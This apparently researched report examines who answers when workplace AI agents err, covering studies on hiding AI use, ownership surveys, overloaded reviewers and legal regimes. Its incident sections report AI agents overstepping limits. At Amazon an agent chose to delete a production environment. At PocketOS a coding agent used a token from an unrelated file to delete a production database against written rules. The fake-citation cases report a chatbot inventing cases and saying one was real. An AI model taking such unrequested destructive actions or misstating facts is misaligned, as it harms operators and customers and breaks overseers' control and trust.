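A manager's own use of AI could also affect her judgement. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 1,261 participants. People who had just worked with an AI rated another person's work more negatively than people who thought they had worked with a human. A manager might do better to appraise her human staff before working with her AI agents.

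The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people who used AI for code or schedules drew much less criticism than those who used it for social tasks. A clerk who uses AI to reconcile accounts may therefore lose less standing than one who uses it to write a colleague's farewell message.

Together, the blame and credit studies suggest that colleagues may credit the AI for successes and blame the person working with it for failures. Nobody has shown that the same observers do both. Kim and colleagues cite contrary research, in which observers held AI users less responsible for what they produced.

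### Why workers hide their use of AI

A worker who expects a penalty can use AI less or hide their use of it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured how much less people use AI when an evaluator can see that they rely on it. He hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations, and used an evaluator's ratings to guide which of them he offered a second job at double pay. The evaluator saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

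Workers who knew that the evaluator could see their reliance on AI switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They relied less on AI even though they had been told that the evaluator would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task, again with AI. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong work records did not help. They seemed to worry mainly about looking unsure of their own judgement.

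Their fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked rehired workers to evaluate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. They did so even though their own pay depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were matched with.

In an ordinary office, where a clerk can often use AI without his manager noticing, hiding it may be more attractive than using it less. Suppose a clerk faces the bonuses in the study by Kim and colleagues, and would lose the whole bonus if caught hiding his use of AI. He gets $2.28 if he admits it and $3.27 if he hides it successfully, so on average hiding it pays better whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 30%. A firm could make honesty more attractive by catching more of the clerks who hide their use, or by no longer paying clerks less for admitting it.

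Some evidence suggests that workers think this way. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, participants in the Reif experiments said they would be less willing to disclose using AI than using other help. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI had done all his good work, and who thinks this stalled a promotion. Some people do more than give AI users bad ratings. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that participants gave up some of their own money to punish people who had used a language model.

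The penalty may shrink as AI becomes routine. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once nearly everyone uses AI, colleagues will learn less about a worker from the fact that he uses it and respond more to what he produces with it. Until then, managers who reward work that looks unaided will tend to get work that looks that way, whether or not AI helped produce it.

Mistakes are harder to trace when workers hide their use of AI. If a clerk's undisclosed AI misreads a supplier's terms, his manager will probably blame the error on carelessness and send him for training, without thinking to check whether the team's official AI agents made the same mistake. The clerk could correct her only by admitting that he had concealed the AI, so he has a strong reason to accept the blame.

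## Where do accountability gaps open in practice?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. When an ordinary machine hurts someone, people can hold its operator responsible for misusing it or its manufacturer for building it badly, because one of them could have known what it would do. A learning machine's behaviour keeps changing as it runs, so Matthias thought neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict or control it well enough to deserve the blame. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

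The usual reply is that someone always chose to deploy the machine. A firm that can't predict what its AI agent will do knows this and takes the risk anyway, much as the owner of a bad-tempered dog does. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility for the machines they build. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, holds a similar view, saying that "the only accountable entity is the human being" (quoted in Aquino, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, 2026).

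The main question is whether accepting a general risk makes a manager responsible for a particular harm she could not foresee. Suppose a finance director tests an invoice agent for months and limits what it can pay, but it still finds an unexpected way to pay a supplier twice. She chose to use the agent, but she also took reasonable care, so blaming her seems harsh. It is fair to ask her to explain what happened whether or not she is to blame. The argument that she accepted the risk is therefore more convincing as a reason to hold her accountable than as a reason to blame her.

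Even if the reply is right, an organisation can still have a practical gap, because the person who chose to deploy the agent may have had no power to prevent a particular mistake and no duty to answer for it. The finance director may be responsible in the philosophers' sense because she approved the agent. But if she moved to another division in March, perhaps nobody will ask her about a double payment in June. And if the supplier updated the model without telling her, she may not have been able to prevent the error. The firm needs to assign someone to answer for the agent's mistakes and give that person the power to make changes.

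### An agent with several bosses and no owner

James Cook, a consultant at IBM, gave Aquino the example of an employee who asks HR's AI agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, calculates how much leave she can take, suggests a plan and files the request. If the calculation is wrong, the responsibility could lie with HR, IT, the compliance department or whoever runs the leave process. HR can correct the policy text and IT can correct the link to the payroll records, but perhaps neither is responsible for testing whether the agent combines the policy and the records correctly. The participant in the Team Agent study who compared the agent to an intern with nine bosses described the same arrangement within a single team.

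Companies give control of AI agents to different teams. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. When asked who mainly decides how agents log in and what they can reach, 28% named the security team, 21% developers or engineers, 19% IT and 9% a specialist identity team. Another 9% reported no clear owner.

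When asked who is responsible if an agent does something unintended, 28% of the same respondents named security or IT, 25% named developers or engineers, and 18% named business or product owners. Only 6% named the person who had set the agent to work, and 15% were unsure. A business owner may therefore have to answer for an agent whose access a technical team controls, although the published totals do not show how often companies divide responsibility and control this way.

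Ordinary workers seem even less certain. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in August 2025, HR Dive reports. About a third said that nobody is responsible for an agent's mistakes or that they did not know who is, while 22% named the person using the agent, 20% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator. In Britain, 39% said that nobody is responsible or that they did not know, according to Greenberg in *Workers Expect AI to Take On a Third Of Their Workload*.

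The 2025 and 2026 surveys put different questions to different people, so the fall from a third to 15% is not evidence of progress. IT and security staff help make these arrangements, so they are likely to know more about them. If that difference is real, it matters, because a clerk who notices that the invoice agent has started ignoring credit notes is not helped by an owner whom only the IT department can name.

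Both surveys also have commercial backing. Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions. In a much larger survey by Deloitte, covering 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte is a consultancy, and respondents judged maturity for themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how many agents lack an owner.

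### Agents the manager does not know about

A worker can hand part of his job to an AI agent without telling anyone. Suppose a clerk gives an agent his login so that it can answer suppliers' emails overnight, and the agent promises one supplier early payment. The manager has to answer for the promise, although she had no chance to forbid the arrangement. The clerk could have prevented the promise, but if the email looks like his own, the firm will hold him responsible for writing a careless email rather than for sharing his login. The agent may then make another promise the following night.

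Company records often make it hard to tell whether an agent or a person took an action. In Baron's survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 31% said agents in their organisation operate under a human user's identity, and 43% said agents use a shared account. Only 32% said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Stopping an agent is also awkward when it uses an employee's identity, because disabling that identity locks the employee out as well. Disabling the agent's identity and cancelling its active sessions were the most common ways of cutting off an agent, each named by 49%.

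The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in April that 82% of organisations in another of its surveys had AI agents they did not know about, and that 65% had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. The incidents did not necessarily involve the unknown agents. The figures also do not measure what managers know, since a manager may know about an agent that the security team has missed. Asana's survey, which is more relevant to managers, found that nearly a third of organisations let employees create agents without management approval, while only 12% review the agents that employees create.

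### A reviewer who cannot refuse

In Baron's survey, 53% of respondents said their organisation requires human approval or review for an AI agent's high-impact or sensitive actions. The reviewer has to answer for the action because her name is on the approval, but she can prevent a mistake only if she has time to check the action and the power to reject it.

Suppose a finance manager has five hours to approve or refuse 200 payment packets. Reading one properly takes six minutes, so she can read 50. If one packet in ten deserves refusal, and each refusal takes her another half hour to justify in writing, the average packet takes nine minutes and she can read only 33. She signs the other 167 unread. Only the person who set her workload could have prevented a mistake in those, but nobody will ask that person about a duplicate invoice.

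One documented example comes from the health insurer Cigna, although it involved older software rather than an AI agent. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software flagged claims for refusal and its doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and said the process sped up payment for routine treatments. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a signature on one of those refusals did not mean that a doctor had considered the case.

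A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the power to reject a decision. The bank branch managers Lee and colleagues interviewed had to explain loan refusals they could seldom change. Nobody has measured well how common such positions are. In a study by HFS Research, 53% of companies relied on people to make their AI systems trustworthy, but in unclear ways. Altimetrik commissioned the study, and its chief executive used the results to argue for better accountability. "Unclear" could describe a reviewer without authority or merely a badly written job description.

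### An agent with more access than the person who directs it

Computer scientists have known about this problem since at least 1988, when Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy*. A program that users could run on a shared computer had permission to write to a protected folder, where it recorded statistics. The folder also held the company's billing records, which users could not change. One user told the program to save its output under the name of the billing file. The computer allowed this because the program had permission to write to the folder, and the billing records were lost.

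An AI agent can put a clerk in the same position. If the finance agent can change suppliers' bank details and the clerk can't, he may change them by asking the agent to "fix" a rejected payment, without realizing that his request could do that. The administrator who granted the agent's access could have limited it, but she didn't know about the clerk's request.

In Baron's survey, 23% of respondents said an agent's access usually depends on the permissions of the person making the request. Another 58% described other arrangements, such as preset rules, the agent's own permissions or a shared account. In those organisations, an agent can have more access than the person using it, though the survey did not measure how often this happens. Separately, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than their task requires. This is a different problem, because a senior engineer's agent can have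 far more access than its task requires without having more than the engineer does.

### The disruption at Amazon

A reported disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, involved this kind of excess. According to the Financial Times, whose report The Standard summarised, AWS engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make some changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system used by customers for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. Amazon published a reply the day after the Financial Times report.

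| | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening | User error, specifically misconfigured access controls |
| Scale | 13 hours | An "extremely limited" interruption to one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions |
| Role of AI | The agent chose to delete the environment | None: any developer tool or manual action could have caused it |
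| Second outage | Another outage involving AI tools | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

The two accounts of the cause could both be true. According to The Stack, an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Those permissions would have allowed the deletion, and if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro then chose it. In its published reply, Amazon mentions neither the 13 hours nor what Kiro did.

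Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but it is less clear that one would have. Amazon could test this by comparing how often engineers with similar permissions cause outages with and without an agent. The Decoder reports that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the company gave no figures, and its internal report on the incident is not public. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that does not blame the agent.

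"User error" may also cover the actions of two people, since one engineer used the role and someone else, such as a colleague, may have configured it. If so, the engineer could have supervised Kiro more closely but may not have known how much it could access. Blaming the user would then put the engineer in something like a moral crumple zone.

The second outage remains in dispute. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been two outages in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder reports that, according to Amazon, the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". That statement doesn't rule out a problem elsewhere in Amazon, so both accounts could be true.

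Afterwards, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to its live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access in the morning would not see the agent's plan to delete something that afternoon. Requiring the colleague to approve each change could stop a bad deletion, if the colleague has time to read the plan and can refuse it.

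### How an agent deleted PocketOS's data

Amazon both supplied the agent and employed the engineer. When different companies supply the agent, the model and the computers it works on, each can blame another. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, posted a long account the day after, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

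On Friday 24 April, Crane was using Cursor, a coding agent from the company of the same name, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. The rest took very little time:

1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had did not match what the system expected.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
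3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and did not ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

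Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer and that the deletion took nine seconds. He then started getting texts because systems were going down. The most recent backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping rebuild the reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

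The data had survived, and Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered it. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. Asked why it had carried out the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, had not checked, and had broken its instructions. This is weaker evidence than Crane suggests when he describes the agent as "on the record", because the agent wrote the explanation afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and it may be only a plausible story. The command itself is better evidence, and Crane and Railway published the same version of it.

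### What each party could have prevented

| Party | What it could have done | Whom it blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | Kept the token where the agent could not read it, and a recent backup with another company | Cursor and Railway |
| Cursor | Blocked the command, or made the agent ask first | No public statement that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Anthropic | Trained the model to ask before doing anything irreversible | No public statement that Tom's Hardware had seen |
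| Railway | Delayed the deletion, and made clear how much the token could do | The customer's AI and its token, while admitting a flaw in its own system |

Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and left Anthropic's responsibility for later. He had given the agent written safety rules, and he quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop destructive commands. But he does not say whether he had let Cursor run commands without asking him, which would affect how much of the failure was Cursor's. ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware had seen nothing from either company by the time Railway restored the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

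Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an old route into the system, and acknowledged that this route lacked the deletion delay Railway applied elsewhere. Customers could restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it on Railway's dashboard, but a deletion command sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands and to the backups.

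The two sides still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, so every one had complete control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or even one environment, though he admits that Railway did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Apart from a login system meant for outside apps, the narrower tokens he describes are limited in where they work rather than in what they can do there. A token restricted to staging would have saved the database. But if Crane needed to change web addresses on the live system, a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

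Crane and Cooper also describe Railway's response differently. Cooper said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. In a post written more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane complained that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and that its chief executive had not responded publicly. Yet in the same post, Crane said he contacted Cooper on X within ten minutes, and he quoted Cooper's reply: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Crane later praised him for stepping in quickly. Most likely, Cooper saw the first message but did not get involved in the recovery until much later.

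### Why everyone could rely on someone else

Any one of several safeguards would have saved the data or made it easy to restore, which made it tempting for each party to leave the job to the others. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attempts a disastrous deletion once a year, that the loss would be $100,000, and that the customer, the agent's supplier and the host can each install a safeguard that stops 90% of such losses. If the other two safeguards are working, the customer's expected loss is only $1,000 a year and adding his own saves $900, so a customer who believes they are working will sensibly decline to pay $5,000 a year for a separate backup. If neither of them exists, that backup would save him $90,000 a year.

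There was no complete accountability gap towards the car rental firms, since Crane had to answer to them, did so, and could have kept another backup. The gap concerns the agent's decision to delete something nobody had asked it to touch. Crane had forbidden this in writing, but he could not change how the model weighed the instruction. Cursor and Anthropic could, but a small customer has little power to make either company explain itself. Crane also had no realistic chance of stopping the agent, because nine seconds is hardly enough time to read the command. He could only have supervised it by limiting beforehand what it could do.

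Railway answered and changed its product within days. By then, according to Leib, Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views. The attention probably helped. Without it, a customer might have waited longer for the data and never received a public explanation. Crane also wrote that he had contacted lawyers, another way for a small company to get an answer from a supplier.

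## What does the law require of the employer and the supervising person?

A company can decide which employee answers for an AI agent, but an outsider who loses money needs a legal rule that binds the company. The main rule for human workers is vicarious liability, under which an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a finance clerk carelessly sends a supplier's bank details to a fraudster, the supplier can sue the firm, and the firm cannot avoid liability by proving that it trained and supervised the clerk well.

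The usual reasons for the rule are that the employer profits from the work, controls how people do it and can insure against mistakes. The rule does not apply to AI agents, even though all three reasons apply to them just as well.

### Why vicarious liability does not cover an AI agent

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point in response to scholars who want to extend the doctrine to AI agents. An AI agent cannot commit a tort, because in most countries only a legal person can owe a duty or be sued, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss?* explains. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, says the doctrine fails when no human acted at the moment of harm. The law of agency, which lets one party act for another,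 has the same limit, since the standard American definition, quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), describes a relationship between two persons.

The firm can still be liable for its own negligence in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent. The injured supplier then has to show that someone at the firm was careless about the agent, whereas for a clerk's mistake it would be enough to show that the clerk was careless. The manager's checking therefore becomes evidence in the case. If the firm took reasonable care and the agent erred anyway, the supplier may bear a loss that the firm would have paid for if a clerk had made the same mistake.

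American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. When the precaution is a manager's check, which misses some errors, she should make it if

cost of the check < error rate × detection rate × loss per error.

Suppose reading a payment packet costs $6 of the manager's time, she detects 70% of errors, and an error costs a supplier $1,000. If the agent errs on 2% of packets, a check prevents an average loss of $14, so she should read them all. If it errs on 0.5%, a check prevents an average loss of only $3.50, and she may reasonably leave most unread. She can defend that choice only if the firm has measured the error rate since the last model update. Courts seldom do this calculation, but they ask what the firm knew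 about the risk.

Scholars disagree about how far to change the law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law needs only targeted refinements. Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Brady discusses in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, would go further, treating harm caused by a corporation's algorithms much like harm caused by its employees. A firm would then pay for some errors it could not have prevented, as it already does for its employees. Kolt (2026) adds that the usual ways to control human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents that act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. This supports placing the cost on the firm, since it is the only party that such incentives can still influence.

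A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

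In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

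Rivers found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, which is narrower than ruling that a company must pay for whatever its AI gets wrong. The airline had given Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked, so he did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. He also did not need to ask which employee was in charge of it. The chatbot only supplied information, whereas an AI agent might have issued the refund. The ruling is also a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts.

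Companies that supply AI software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that employers could have made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. Under this theory, the agent is Workday, a legal person, rather than its software. The judge decided only whether the claim could go ahead.

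### What the EU requires of overseers

Negligence law applies after someone suffers a loss, whereas the EU's AI Act sets rules in advance for how organisations supervise AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems that select job applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance.

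The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classifies a law firm's system as high-risk if it scores associates on their billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to email, and uses the score to hand out client work. The guidance does not classify a courier company's system for spotting misrouted parcels as high-risk, because the system evaluates parcels rather than staff. It also exempts a tool that only compiles attendance records into a monthly report. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a company cannot avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision if the tool's scores or shortlists meaningfully shape who gets the job.

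An invoice agent like Heath Ledger would therefore not be high-risk merely because it recommends payments. It could become high-risk if the firm also used it to score the clerks' speed and assign disputed bills based on those scores. The act is mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, so much of the everyday supervision of a mixed team falls outside its high-risk rules.

For systems that are covered, the act divides the work between the supplier and the employer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

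- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The employer must then assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26* text. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it on them. To have the required authority, a manager must be able to reject the system's recommendations. The required support arguably includes enough time to do so.

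The requirement about automation bias is weak. A warning did not protect the students in Skitka's flight simulator, so people can be aware of the bias and still not resist it. The employer sets the workload, which also affects how well people check, but the provision is addressed to the supplier. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise the bias. An organisational chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversight can do the job, yet many companies point to one and assume it proves they have complied, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

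These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, regulates daily management more closely but covers only digital labour platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and must evaluate at least every two years how the systems' decisions affect workers. The overseers must be competent, trained and authorised to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation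 and a review of important decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so courts have had almost no chance to interpret it.

### Lawyers who answer for people and tools

The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, already require a supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and other staff meet professional standards. She is personally responsible for a subordinate's violation if she ordered it, or knew of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. In 2012 the association changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the title of one rule to make it clearer that the rule covers outside services.

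The association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on its use, and supervisors should see that staff receive training and follow the policies. The amount of checking required varies with the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread every contract in a large set, but lawyers must check the authorities they cite to a court. The opinion is advisory, although courts and state regulators take such opinions seriously.

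In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on two lawyers and their firm for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it answered yes, according to Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*. The other had signed the brief without checking it. Courts have since had to decide more precisely who should pay when several people handled a document.

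In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (February 2025), a federal judge in Wyoming held that a lawyer who signs a court document must make a reasonable inquiry into it and cannot delegate that duty. A lawyer had used his firm's in-house AI tool to add cases to a motion, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for letting him add their signatures to a motion they had not read.

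In *Garner v. Kadince* (May 2025), an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to draft a petition to the Utah Court of Appeals that contained errors. The firm dismissed the clerk, but the court sanctioned the lawyer who signed the petition, because lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate, whoever drafts them. He had to pay the other side's legal fees, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal charity.

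In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned a practice group leader at the firm Butler Snow whose name was on two motions and who had not checked their citations. A partner in the group had used ChatGPT to add citations, and another colleague had signed the motions. The judge reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had failed to deter other lawyers. She did not sanction the firm, because it had a policy on AI, had warned its lawyers and had responded thoroughly once the problem came to light.

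In *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025), a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its citations into a brief without knowing where they came from. The special master, a retired judge appointed by the court, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. He did not penalise the individual lawyers because they had admitted the mistake and apologised.

The rulings on individuals are fairly consistent. Anyone who signs a document or is named on it is treated as having promised that they checked it, and trusting a colleague or not knowing about the AI is no excuse. The rulings on firms are harder to reconcile, but the facts also differed. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers beforehand, whereas in *Lacey* nobody at either firm checked the citations, even after the special master had questioned some of them.

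The English High Court's judgment in *Ayinde* (June 2025) dealt with two cases involving false citations. Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, wrote that guidance on AI was not enough on its own. She called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would in future ask whether those leaders had met their responsibilities.

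Fake citations are unusually easy for lawyers to catch, though, because anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. A finance manager may have no equally quick way to tell whether an invoice is a duplicate, so a rule that treats every signature as a personal guarantee would be much harsher on her.

### Brokers, bankers and their supervisors

Brokerage firms in the United States have more detailed rules. Their regulator, FINRA, states in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Under the main rule, *3110. Supervision*, a firm must have written procedures, put a qualified person with authority in charge of each type of business, assign every registered employee to a particular supervisor, and keep a record of who the supervisors were and when. Final responsibility stays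 with the firm.

An AI agent is not a registered employee, so the rule does not require a firm to assign it a supervisor. But its work falls within some type of business, and the person in charge of that business has to supervise that work. The rule also requires procedures that stop supervisors from supervising their own activities. If a broker's AI agent counts as part of her own activity, which seems the natural reading, someone else should review what it does.

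Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, warns in the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may not be as transparent or predictable as ordinary supervision assumes. The post creates no new requirements. FINRA's *GenAI* guidance for 2026 likewise only suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, track its actions, limit its behaviour and decide where a human should step in.

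FINRA's report for 2027 is more specific and suggests narrow access for AI agents, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). These are suggested practices, but a firm that ignored them and then suffered a loss would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

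Britain goes further in making individuals responsible. Under its Senior Managers Regime, the top managers of banks and other financial firms each have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, regulators can punish her personally, but only if they show that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. David Geale, an executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told a parliamentary committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to the recruiter FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*.

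It is unclear what those steps are for an AI agent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard looks for part of the answer in past cases about IT systems. In one, regulators fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 in 2023. TSB had moved its customers to a new system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready, without finding out whether the supplier's subcontractors were ready too. A senior manager who accepts a supplier's word that an updated agent is safe would take much the same risk.

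The law firm HFW reports in *AI in financial services* that the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

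### Who must answer, and what counts as care

| Rules | Who faces the consequences | Does the law require a designated person? | What shows reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt* | The company | No | Steps to make the AI accurate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The employer and the supplier | Yes, to oversee the system | Competent overseers with authority and support, monitoring, logs |
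| Platform Work Directive | The platform | Yes, to oversee the system | Enough overseers, regular evaluation, human review |
| American lawyers | The signing lawyer, sometimes the supervisor or firm | Yes, the signer | For the signer, checking the citations; for a firm, policies and training |
| FINRA | The firm, and sometimes the supervisor | Yes, for each type of business | Written procedures, qualified supervisors, recorded reviews |
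| UK senior managers | The firm and the senior manager | Yes, for each area of responsibility | Reasonable steps for someone in that position |

A lawyer who signs a brief has to check each citation. A brokerage firm or a British senior manager usually has to show that a sensible system was in place, even if it let some errors through. A manager whose agents produce 800 items a week can therefore satisfy a rule about systems by checking a sample, but sampling is not enough if her signature on each item counts as a guarantee.

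The regimes also apply to people at different levels. The British rules apply to the executive who approved the agent and set the budget for checking it, while the signature rule applies to whoever handled the document last. The finance manager at a bank is probably too junior to count legally as a senior manager, but broader conduct rules still require her to act with care.

### Do these duties create scapegoats?

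A firm can satisfy a duty to designate someone to oversee an AI agent by writing a name on a form. If that person has no power over the agent, the law has helped to create a moral crumple zone, where the firm can tell a regulator that it had human oversight and still publicly blame that person for the failure.

The lawyers' cases are weak evidence for this objection, because the lawyers whom the courts punished could have looked up the citations and refused to sign. The objection is stronger for a finance manager who has to approve more packets than she has time to read, because punishing her would not give the next manager more time.

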